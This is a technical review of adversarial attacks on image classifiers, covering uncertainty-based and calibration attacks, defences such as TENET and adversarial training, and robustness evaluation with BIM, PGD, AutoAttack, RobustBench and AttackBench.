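A small budget makes the differences between the iterative attacks easier to see, because at 8/255 any of them would probably make an undefended network fail on almost every image. But an ordinary image file does not preserve a perturbation this small. Saving a picture in whole grey levels rounds a change of 0.2 back to zero. On an enlarged image, whose values are already fractions, rounding can shift a value by up to half a level, more than twice the perturbation. The CIFAR-10 column therefore describes attacks on numbers fed directly into the network and is not comparable with results at 8/255.

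### Later work on the hybrid idea

In April 2022, Tuna and colleagues published *Uncertainty as a Swiss army knife*, which again combines the loss with epistemic uncertainty to make adversarial images. They report that the attack was effective on the same three datasets. Tuna's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Using uncertainty metrics in adversarial machine learning*, covers uncertainty as a tool for both attack and defence. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison between the loss-based, uncertainty-based and hybrid attacks.

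*Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) also combines loss and uncertainty, but in a different way, so it is not a replication. It trains a separate network to choose a mask, which marks the parts of an image to alter. The objective adds the epistemic uncertainty of the masked image to the adversarial loss and subtracts a penalty for the size of the mask. The uncertainty term thus influences where the image changes, while the loss determines how it changes. The hybrid has a similar effect, but as a by-product of adding two signs, which cancel where they are opposite.

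### The uncertainty-based reversal

The reversal defence from the 2022 follow-up tries to restore an adversarial image before the model classifies it. It is meant for attacks such as DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves the image to the nearest decision boundary. *TENET* gives the procedure:

1. Classify the incoming image and store the predicted label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label with dropout off, and the gradient of the uncertainty with dropout on.
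3. Set the uncertainty gradient to zero on every pixel where the two gradients agree.
4. Move the remaining pixels by α against the sign of the uncertainty gradient, and clip the result to a small budget.
5. Stop if the predicted label changes. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to a fixed number of iterations.

Step 3 of the printed algorithm compares the gradient entries themselves. They are almost never equal, so the comparison must be between their signs.

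The hybrid moves only the pixels where the loss and uncertainty gradients have the same sign, and the reversal moves only those where the signs differ. Where they differ, a step against the uncertainty gradient is a step along the loss gradient, so the reversal raises the loss for the predicted class on every pixel it moves. In effect, it is a small BIM attack on the model's current prediction, with some pixels left out.

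This makes it easy to see which images the reversal can restore. The table gives attack success rates before and after the reversal, using the average epistemic uncertainty as in the original proposal. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a confidence setting that controls how far past the boundary it pushes an image.

| Attack | MNIST, before | MNIST, after | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
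| DeepFool, L∞ | 21.60% | 0.07% | 76.23% | 1.21% |
| Carlini and Wagner, zero confidence | 67.71% | 0.00% | 78.26% | 5.50% |
| Carlini and Wagner, high confidence | 21.15% | 16.87% | 74.39% | 73.44% |
| FGSM | 13.25% | 9.04% | 62.91% | 60.23% |
| BIM | 38.94% | 31.47% | 77.92% | 77.67% |

The reversal undid nearly every attack that ended close to the boundary, which agrees with the 95% worst-case success rate that Tuna and colleagues report. But it restored only a fifth of BIM's adversarial images on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. The reversal's budget was 0.02 on MNIST and 0.2/255 on CIFAR-10, much less than BIM's 0.1 and 4/255, so it could not move an image back from far inside the wrong class.

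Step 3 makes the 95% weaker evidence about uncertainty than it first appears. An image that has barely crossed the boundary should return after almost any push away from the wrong class, regardless of where the dropout variance peaks. *TENET* reports a more informative test that omits step 3 and only lowers the uncertainty. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced DeepFool's success rate from 59.96% to 9.98% under an L∞ limit and from 57.72% to 12.90% under an L2 limit. Lowering uncertainty restored about four in five of the successfully attacked images, which suggests that for most of them the uncertainty peaked beyond the boundary. This test used the ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty for the predicted class, so the result applies to dropout variance only if the two measures behave alike.

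*TENET* combines the reversal with defensive distillation to protect against BIM. Distillation trains a network on another network's predictions, with logits divided by a "temperature" of 20 to 100 during training but not during use. On MNIST, distillation alone lowered BIM's success rate to 1.04%, and adding the reversal lowered it only to 1.03%, so distillation provided nearly all of the protection.

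*TENET* attributes the effect to gradients that shrink almost to zero, the weakness of cross-entropy on inflated logits described earlier. These small gradients do not make the network hard to fool, since Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded on 75.57% of images against the distilled network alone, even at zero confidence. Adding the reversal lowered the success rate to 0.01%, or 0.76% when the attack used high confidence.

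These results come from attacks that ignore the reversal. The paper's one adaptive test covers two other components, a median filter and a step that reduces the number of grey levels. It approximates both with the identity function when computing gradients, but still relies on gradients that distillation has made useless. A stronger test would run BIM with the margin loss, include the reversal in the attack, and continue well past the decision boundary.

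The defence is also slow. Classifying a batch of 64 MNIST images took 1.51 seconds with it and 4.12 milliseconds without it, a factor of about 370. On clean images, the version based on average epistemic uncertainty lowered MNIST accuracy from 99.11% to 99.00%. The version based on the ratio lowered accuracy more on the other datasets, from 92.61% to 90.18% on Fashion-MNIST and from 79.38% to 77.84% on CIFAR-10.

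## Testing whether the uncertainty estimate itself can be shifted

Tuna and colleagues raise a model's uncertainty to make it misclassify an image. An attacker may also want to change the uncertainty estimate for its own sake, because people and programs act on it. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a specialist whenever the classifier is unsure. Raising the uncertainty on every scan would overload the specialists, and lowering it would let doubtful diagnoses go unchecked. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) call raising the uncertainty an under-confidence attack and lowering it an over-confidence attack.

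An attack on the uncertainty estimate is measured by the change it causes in the entropy of the predictions, or in how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A success rate cannot measure it, because the predicted label may stay the same. Some attacks allow only changes that preserve the label, so that anyone who monitors only accuracy sees nothing wrong.

### Objectives and the uncertainty span

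The BIM loop needs only a new loss. For under-confidence, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, take the cross-entropy between the prediction and a uniform target, which gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C:

L_uniform = −(1/C) Σₖ log pₖ

The attack lowers this loss, so it subtracts the signed step, as a targeted attack does.

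To make the model over-confident, the attack instead lowers −log p_ŷ, where ŷ is the class the model predicts for the original image. Neither objective requires the true label.

The uniform target has an advantage over maximising entropy directly, because its gradient stays large when the model is confident. The gradient with respect to logit zᵢ is pᵢ − 1/C. For logits of 12, 2 and 1, this is about (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), while no component of the entropy gradient exceeds 0.001 in magnitude. Multiplying the logits by ten leaves the uniform-target gradient almost unchanged but shrinks the entropy gradient to below 10⁻⁴¹, where rounding destroys most of it.

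However, lowering the loss can also lower the entropy. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 have a loss of 3.53 and an entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a lower loss, 2.03, but also a lower entropy, 0.39. The first set has the higher loss because one class has almost no probability, which the loss penalises heavily. An attack should therefore keep the image with the highest entropy it has found, whatever its loss.

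The uncertainty span of an image is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy that an attacker can reach within the budget. Testers estimate it by running the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering attacks from the same image and subtracting the lower final entropy from the higher, then average over the test set. With natural logarithms, the span for C classes is at most log C, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Because either attack may miss the true extreme, the measured span is a lower bound.

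### Reversing a confidence ranking

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv attack systems that accept only a model's most confident answers and pass the rest to an expert. Their method computes the sign of the confidence gradient once per image. It moves correctly classified images towards lower confidence and misclassified ones towards higher confidence. If the step would change the predicted label, the method halves the step and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Unlike the two objectives above, this attack needs the true label to choose its direction.

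The damage score is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every share of answers that a user might accept and multiplied by 1,000. For a ResNet-50 with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, an attack with ε = 0.005 raised this score from 69.9 to 555.4. A random ranking would score about 240, and a ranking that put every wrong answer above every right one would score about 582, so the attack almost completely reversed the ranking. The average change was little more than half a grey level, and accuracy stayed the same.

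They also tested models that rank their answers by the variance across ten passes with dropout on. The attack followed the gradient of either the ordinary softmax score, with dropout off, or the variance itself. In the results, higher scores mean more damage.

| Model | Gradient followed | No attack | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Softmax score | 120.4 | 370.6 | 624.3 | 444.9 |
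| MobileNetV2 | Dropout variance | 119.5 | 322.3 | 453.2 | 414.3 |
| VGG16 | Softmax score | 112.1 | 361.6 | 565.9 | 448.0 |
| VGG16 | Dropout variance | 112.4 | 297.1 | 414.5 | 394.3 |

The softmax score's advantage held at every budget. The paper's scores measure the ranking, though, and it does not report how far the variance itself moved. The two attacks also ended up with different perturbation sizes. On MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.005, the average step after halving was 0.0019 for the softmax score and 0.0015 for the variance, so part of the gap may come from the variance attack's smaller steps.

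Ledda and colleagues (2023) found the same order with an iterative attack. They ran 150 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with budgets of up to 8/255, and tried only to lower the uncertainty. Raising the average probability of the predicted class reduced the dropout variance more than minimising the variance directly did. A tester who wants to shift dropout variance should therefore try attacking the softmax score as well as the variance itself.

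In the table, the largest budget did less damage than the middle one. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the search must have missed a more damaging one. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that a single large step overshoots and suggest repeating small steps, as BIM does.

### Calibration attacks

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 80% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these gaps, weighted by group size.

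Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, try to raise this error without changing any predicted label. They test under-confidence and over-confidence attacks, as well as a "maximum miscalibration" attack, which lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones. A fourth attack moves the model's confidence on each image to a randomly chosen level. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with 88.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The attacks used the model's outputs but not its gradients.

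| Attack | ECE | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 91.6% |
| Under-confidence | 0.540 | 46.5% |
| Over-confidence | 0.124 | 99.6% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.606 | 50.2% |
| Random confidence | 0.558 | 51.4% |

The over-confidence attack looks weak only because the model is accurate. If every prediction had 100% confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) would only reach the error rate, about 0.12. On a vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolutions), the same attack improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 0.064 to 0.043, because the model had been under-confident. A tester who reported only the ECE would miss that mean confidence had risen from 88.2% to 97.4%.

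Raising confidence also took more queries than lowering it. Starting from images with about 90% confidence, the attack on the ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten points and 36.5 to raise it by as much. Much of this difference arises because raising confidence towards 100% requires a larger change in the logits. With two classes, moving from 90% to 80% changes the gap between the logits by 0.8, while moving from 90% to 99% changes it by 2.4. On the transformer, the averages were 20 and 884 queries, a difference too large for this effect to explain.

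Obadinma and colleagues also tested whether averaging two models helps. They used PGD to lower the transformer's confidence and gave the altered images to an ensemble of the transformer and the ResNet-50. The ensemble's mean confidence fell from 92.0% to 63.7%, but its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. The ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the ensemble's accuracy must have fallen to about 69% or less, even though the attack preserves the transformer's labels.

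These attacks are harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector that analyses the frequencies in an image had an AUC of 100% against ordinary PGD but 74.9% against the under-confidence version.

### Spans of adversarially trained models

It is disputed whether a defence against misclassification also protects the uncertainty estimate. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) argues that such defences protect accuracy but do not protect calibration enough. Galil and El-Yaniv likewise report no significant benefit from adversarial training, although their figures show some benefit at ε = 0.0005. There, their attack raised the damage score of an ordinary EfficientNet from 69.1 to 291.5, and that of an adversarially trained one only from 73.4 to 144.7. The benefit disappeared at ε = 0.005. They tested only one adversarially trained model,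 whose training method came from a paper on improving image recognition.

Ledda and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test. They attacked 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, using 8,000 images from each dataset. Each attack ran 150 iterations of PGD under an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table includes the models with the narrowest and widest spans on each dataset.

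| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli and colleagues (2022), CIFAR-10 | 85.71% | 52.48% | 0.335 |
| Peng and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.368 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.03% | 49.25% | 0.821 |
| Xu and colleagues (2023), CIFAR-10 | 93.69% | 63.89% | 0.920 |
| Liu and colleagues (2023), ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 78.02% | 58.48% | 1.348 |
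| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet | 62.56% | 29.22% | 2.272 |

The table omits a CIFAR-10 model by Kang and colleagues, which had a span of only 0.149. Ledda and colleagues mark this result as unreliable because the model's design is known to mask gradients.

The spans are 15% to 40% of the maximum possible entropy on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 33% on ImageNet. An attacker can therefore still shift these models' uncertainty considerably. The classification tests include no undefended model for comparison, so it is unclear how much adversarial training helped.

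The paper directly compares an undefended model with an adversarially trained one only on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations, the mean span was 2.64 for the undefended model and 0.25 for the adversarially trained one, out of a maximum of 3.04. The two models also have different architectures, so training may not account for the whole tenfold gap. Training the same architecture both ways would show how much of the gap is due to training.

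Models with higher robust accuracy tend to have narrower spans, but the relationship is loose. Across the 14 reliable CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between high robust accuracy and narrow span is about 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The model with the narrowest span has one of the lowest robust accuracies.

That model also shows a weakness of the span as a measure. Its confidence on clean images is on average 39 percentage points below its accuracy. A model that always gave every class the same probability would have a span of zero and be useless, so a span needs to be read alongside clean calibration. (The paper measures this with a signed version of the ECE. Its formula subtracts accuracy from confidence, but its text and results treat positive values as under-confidence, so anyone coding the formula literally would get the opposite signs.)

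In another test, Ledda and colleagues perturbed images from classes that the CIFAR-10 models had never seen, lowering the entropy of the models' predictions so that the images would pass as familiar. They then checked whether entropy could still separate these images from ordinary ones. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the AUC fell from about 0.82 to about 0.65 for most of the six models. For the model with the widest span, it fell from 0.840 to 0.348, which is worse than guessing. For that model on this dataset, the result is hard to reconcile with their statement that the attacks did not completely break the models' uncertainty.

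### The argument that adversarial training narrows the span

Ledda and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, for two classes and unlimited training data. Suppose that images like x truly belong to class A with probability z. If the model predicts A with probability α, its average cross-entropy loss on them is

−z log α − (1 − z) log(1 − α)

This is lowest at α = z, so ordinary training leads to a perfectly calibrated model. In adversarial training, the attacker lowers the probability of whichever class is correct by some amount β, and the loss becomes

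−z log(α − β) − (1 − z) log(1 − α − β)

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the adversarially trained model predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9, so its entropy on the clean image is 0.57 instead of 0.33. Their theorem proves only that this starting entropy is higher.

The claim about the span depends on two further points. If the entropy starts higher, an over-confidence attack can reduce it further. For under-confidence attacks, they point out that entropy with two classes peaks at the decision boundary, so a model that keeps more images from crossing the boundary also keeps more of them from reaching maximum entropy.

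The second step depends on adversarial training making β smaller. Suppose instead that an attacker can shift the probability by 0.2 in both of the example's models. The ordinary model's probability then ranges from 0.7 to 1, and its entropy from 0 to 0.61. The adversarially trained model's probability ranges from 0.54 to 0.94, and its entropy from 0.23 to 0.69. The adversarially trained model has the narrower entropy range but the higher maximum, so the under-confidence attack works better against it in absolute terms. Adversarial training usually does reduce β, but β is an input to the theory, which doesn't show how large the reduction is.

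With more classes, guaranteeing that the label cannot change no longer guarantees that entropy stays well below its maximum. A ten-class model that gives one class a probability of 0.19 and the others 0.09 each has an entropy of 2.27, close to the maximum of 2.30, even though its top class is more than twice as probable as any other.

The assumption of unlimited data removes epistemic uncertainty. The experiments also exclude it, because they measure only the entropy of single deterministic networks. The results therefore do not show that adversarial training protects dropout variance. Ledda and colleagues acknowledge these limits and propose testing adversarially trained Bayesian networks next.

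### Bayesian networks and ensembles

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. To make a prediction, it draws several sets of weights and averages the results, much as Monte Carlo dropout averages over passes. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes an attack on the uncertainty of a very small Bayesian network on MNIST, with two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

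One of their attacks uses the uniform target again, but applies it to the averaged prediction. The logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, so a gradient estimated from a few draws is biased. They correct the bias by varying the number of draws at random and weighting the results so that the errors cancel on average.

With an L2 budget of 0.5, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.018, the attacks sharply raised the entropy of MNIST digits. Lowering the entropy of letters, which the network had never seen, was harder, but either change alone made entropy nearly useless for telling digits from letters. A larger or adversarially trained network might resist better, but Arce and colleagues did not test one on this task.

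Their regression experiments clarify when an attack on uncertainty moves an input away from the training data, as Tuna and colleagues expect it to. With ten training points, raising a linear model's predicted variance mostly moved the input away from the data. With 1,000 points, such attacks were ineffective because nearly all the remaining uncertainty was noise, which the model treats as the same everywhere. But when the two input variables were strongly correlated, an attack succeeded even with 1,000 points because the data barely varied in some directions.

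*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) combines adversarial training with Bayesian networks. It trains networks on attacked MNIST images, or on an equal mix of attacked and clean ones. Its test attacks include a version of PGD that maximises predictive entropy rather than disagreement between the sampled networks.

Studies of ensembles appear to disagree. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles resisted their attack better than a single network, and that larger ensembles resisted it better than smaller ones. But Ledda and colleagues (2023) found that an ensemble of five networks was the least robust method they tested. At 8/255, their attacks reduced the ensemble's variance to around 10⁻⁶, compared with around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout.

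The size of the budget may explain much of this. In the first study, at ε = 0.0005, the damage score was 269.0 for one ResNet-50 and 133.7 for an ensemble of ten. At ε = 0.005, the scores were 555.4 and 510.5, so the ensemble had lost most of its advantage. A budget of 8/255 is about six times larger still. The studies also make different comparisons, since one compares ensembles with single networks and the other compares them with dropout. An ensemble's members are fixed, so an attacker can tune the image to the exact networks that will classify it, whereas dropout samples a new set of units on each pass.

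## Measuring success and perturbation size, and checking a comparison

For an attack that aims at a wrong label, researchers report either a success rate or a robust accuracy. A reader who knows the model's clean accuracy can turn one into the other:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

Tuna and colleagues' MNIST network had a clean accuracy of 99.05%, and loss-based BIM-A had a success rate of 82.56%. The network therefore still classified 0.9905 × (1 − 0.8256), or 17.3%, of all test images correctly under this attack. The hybrid attack's success rate was 85.14%, which leaves 14.7% correctly classified. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 89.07%, the same two attacks leave 9.4% and 8.0%.

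Robust accuracy and success rate can rank models in opposite orders. Mahdi and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES and MART, two forms of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the TRADES network had 48.84% robust accuracy and the MART network had 47.22%. Their clean accuracies were 82.85% and 79.86%, so the attack's success rate was 41.05% against TRADES and 40.87% against MART. TRADES ranks higher by robust accuracy, but MART ranks higher by success rate because its clean accuracy was lower to begin with. Robust accuracy is the better measure for someone who wants as many correct answers as possible under attack.

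Some papers define the success rate differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides by all test images and counts an image the model already gets wrong as a success with a perturbation of zero, so its success rate is one minus the robust accuracy. This makes little difference for the MNIST network (82.7% instead of 82.6%), but for a model with 60% clean and 30% robust accuracy, the success rate becomes 70% instead of 50%.

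### Fixed budgets and smallest budgets

BIM works within a fixed budget ε, so its natural measure is the success rate at that ε. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so their natural measure is a typical perturbation size, usually the median. A curve of robust accuracy against ε shows both. Its height at ε = 8/255 is the robust accuracy at that budget, and it crosses 50% at the median perturbation size if the model classified every image correctly before the attack.

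Averaging the perturbation size over successes alone is misleading. Suppose attack A fools two of five images, with perturbations of size 1 and 2. Attack B fools the same two images with the same perturbations, and also fools the other three with sizes 6, 7 and 9. The average is 1.5 for A and 5 for B, so A seems to need smaller perturbations, although B did at least as well on every image. Averaging over only the images that both attacks fooled removes this distortion and gives 1.5 for each. Another option is to count each failure as an infinitely large perturbation and take the median over all five images, which is 6 for B and infinite for A.

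With a fixed-budget attack, the perturbation size also depends heavily on the stopping rule. In Feinman and colleagues' experiments, BIM-B perturbations were two to eight times as large as BIM-A perturbations but had the same effect on accuracy. A mean size is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the success rate, the budget and the stopping rule.

A tester can estimate the smallest budget that works by running BIM repeatedly. Cinà and colleagues start at ε = 1/255 and double the budget after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one budget that fails and one that works. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest failing budget and the smallest working one. For an image that needs 5.3/255, the attack fails at 1, 2 and 4 and succeeds at 8. The other six of the ten runs use budgets of 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125, and the last of these succeeds.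 The search assumes that an attack which succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. BIM doesn't guarantee that, since a larger budget can change the path it takes.

### Bounds on the size, pixel scales and rounding

If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the sum of the n squared changes is at most nε², so

L2 norm ≤ ε√n

| Images | n | ε | Largest possible L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
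| MNIST | 784 | 0.15 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 enlarged to 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 0.2/255 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

A reported L2 norm above the limit means that the clipping failed or that the paper's calculations mixed two pixel scales. Counting 1,024 pixels instead of 3,072 values for CIFAR-10 makes the limit too small by a factor of √3. The limit can also be used to calculate the smallest ε consistent with a reported norm. Feinman and colleagues gave no ε for their attacks, but BIM-B's mean L2 norm of 5.37 on MNIST implies that ε was at least 5.37/28, or 0.19.

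Actual norms are usually lower than the limit. Most of an MNIST digit is black, and a black pixel cannot get darker. If the attack tries to darken half of the pixels and they are all already black, the largest norm at ε = 0.15 falls from 4.2 to about 3.0.

Normalisation can change the budget without anyone noticing. With a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.225, a change of 8/255 in raw pixels becomes 0.139 in normalised units. A tester who applies 8/255 after normalisation is therefore testing a budget of only 1.8/255 in raw pixels. The valid range also changes from [0, 1] to [−2, 2.44], so clipping to [0, 1] would alter much of the picture before the attack began. The simplest solution is to make normalisation the model's first layer and run the attack on the raw pixels.

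Rounding matters if the attacked images will be saved. Several CIFAR-10 tests use ε = 0.031 instead of 8/255. On the 0-to-255 scale that is 7.905, and saving an ordinary image file rounds a change of that size to 8, just over the budget. To stay within the budget after rounding, the attack can change each pixel value by at most 7, which is 11% less than 7.905. A tester should round the final images, measure the largest change again, and count only the images that the model still misclassifies.

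### Failed attacks that look like robust models

An attack can only give an upper limit on robust accuracy. When it fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have missed one because of masked gradients, too few steps or a saturated loss. The guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* include several tests that help to tell these cases apart:

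| Change to the test | Expected result | Likely fault if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Replace FGSM with BIM | More successes | Coding error, or steps that are too large |
| Double the number of steps | Almost no change | The attack had not converged |
| Add random starts | Almost no change | The attack was stuck at poor local maxima |
| Raise ε | More successes, eventually 100% | Coding error or masked gradients |
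| Use an attack without gradients | Fewer successes, and almost none on new images | Masked gradients |
| Make the images on a similar, undefended model | Fewer successes than with direct access | Masked gradients |

The test with larger budgets is easy to run, and its result is hard to dispute. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a model still appears accurate at that budget, the attack is broken.

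According to the guidelines, attacks with full access at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one grey level each, although an attack on one defence needed a million. As in the earlier tests, restarts can help more than extra steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%. He used a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of images may explain some of the drop but probably not all.

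Some attacks without gradients estimate the slope from the model's output probabilities, and others need only the predicted label. The crudest kind tries random perturbations, and the guidelines suggest running it on about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand draws each. Random draws can reveal a broken attack, but they cannot establish robustness, because a failure that occurs once in a billion draws has less than a 0.1% chance of turning up in a million.

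Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) show why this check matters in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Their attack on networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) does not follow the gradient of a loss and needs no careful choice of step size. Robust accuracy under their attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD, so PGD had overestimated the robustness of some models.

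A tester who has run several attacks should combine their results image by image. If one attack succeeds on the first and second of four images and another succeeds on the second and third, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they succeed on 75%. Averaging the two rates would hide this gain, which depends on how different the attacks are. According to the guidelines, running both BIM and PGD is therefore less useful than running one of them and a dissimilar attack.

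Passing every check doesn't prove that a defence works. According to the guidelines, some completely ineffective defences would probably pass them all. The guidelines put more weight on adaptive attacks, which a tester designs for the particular defence and runs against all its parts.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack turns some of this advice into a fixed test. Croce and Hein combined four attacks: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, FAB and Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, if FAB restarts after a success, it begins at a random point half as far from the original image as its best adversarial example so far. Square Attack makes random changes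 and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining several attacks in AutoAttack. In their tests, one of the attacks failed dramatically on some models, but at least one of the others always worked well. Attacks that leave the same robust accuracy may also succeed on different images, so the combination is stronger than any single attack. They used the same settings for every model, which makes results comparable but means AutoAttack doesn't adapt to an unusual defence.

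*RobustBench* (2020) introduced the public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and listed both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy anyone had demonstrated for each. The second figure is necessary because AutoAttack, too, gives only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but notes that it contains no undefended models, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy a defence gave up.

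Later attacks try to estimate robustness more accurately with less computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that most methods overestimate robustness even with many iterations, partly because they use as much computation on images they have little chance of attacking successfully as on easier ones. Its attack gives the hardest images a lower priority.

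### AttackBench and the ranking of BIM

Unlike RobustBench, which ranks models, AttackBench ranks attacks. Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 versions, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original implementations. Each version could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary BIM steps. Fixed-budget attacks had to split this allowance across the ten runs of the budget search, leaving about 100 steps per run. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, some of them undefended. The benchmark always kept the best adversarial example an attack had found, even if the attack itself would have returned a worse one.

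The score is called optimality. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful perturbation from any of the attacks as the best known answer. With ε₀ for the budget at which these best answers fool the model on every image, and A(attack) for the area under the curve of robust accuracy from 0 to ε₀, the score is

optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A(attack)) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − A(best))

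(The printed formula has the robust accuracy at ε₀ where the clean accuracy belongs. For the best attack that would be zero.)

This amounts to adding up how far below ε₀ each successful perturbation is. Suppose the best known sizes for three images are 1, 2 and 6, so ε₀ is 6. These sizes are 5, 4 and 0 below ε₀, for a total of 9. An attack that needs sizes of 2, 3 and 8 gets 4, 3 and 0, because 8 is above ε₀ and counts as 0. Its score is 7/9, or 78%.

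The table gives scores for L∞ attacks, in per cent. PDPGD is an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5 | 97 |
| BIM (Foolbox) | 94.6 | 98 |
| PDPGD | 90.8 | 98.2 |
| FGSM | 62.9 | not given |

BIM does very well for such a simple loop. It ranks third on CIFAR-10 and scores a point higher than untargeted Auto-PGD on ImageNet. In a separate CIFAR-10 run that processed one image at a time, BIM scored 95.1 and PGD 93.6. The noise from PGD's random start may explain the difference.

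These scores make the attacks look closer than they are at the usual budgets. The hardest image sets ε₀, and a large ε₀ pushes every score towards 100%. If the third image in the example had needed 60 instead of 6, the same extra unit on each of the other two images would have lowered the attack's score by less than two points instead of 22. A gap of three points in optimality could therefore correspond to a larger gap in robust accuracy at 8/255.

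The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. In the L2 tests on CIFAR-10, the version of BIM in a library called ART eventually fooled the models on 95.7% of images, but it scored 22.6, the lowest of the L2 attacks, because its perturbations were very large. On ImageNet with an L∞ budget, one implementation of Auto-PGD scored 97 and the original 39.1. Cinà and colleagues note that the two use different losses by default, the difference-of-logits ratio and cross-entropy. They ran all attacks with default settings, so tuning could change the ranking.

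### PGD and BIM against AutoAttack

Mahdi and colleagues' 2025 results show how many adversarial examples PGD still misses on adversarially trained models. They attacked six ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The first PGD column uses the cross-entropy loss with 40 steps and five restarts, and the second uses the margin loss with 40 steps.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin loss | AutoAttack |
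|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.17% | 48.36% | 45.83% |
| TRADES | 51.72% | 49.90% | 48.84% |
| MART | 52.71% | 48.84% | 47.22% |
| HAT | 49.93% | 48.65% | 47.41% |
| MemLoss with TRADES | 52.97% | 50.89% | 49.79% |
| MemLoss with HAT | 52.22% | 50.59% | 49.24% |

Ordinary PGD, which uses the cross-entropy loss, overestimates robust accuracy by 2.3 to 5.5 points compared with AutoAttack. The error varies between models, so it also changes their ranking. MART is second of six under PGD but fifth under AutoAttack. Switching to the margin loss removes much of the error, bringing PGD within 1.1 to 2.5 points of AutoAttack. PGD with the margin loss is a stronger attack than PGD with cross-entropy on five of the six networks.

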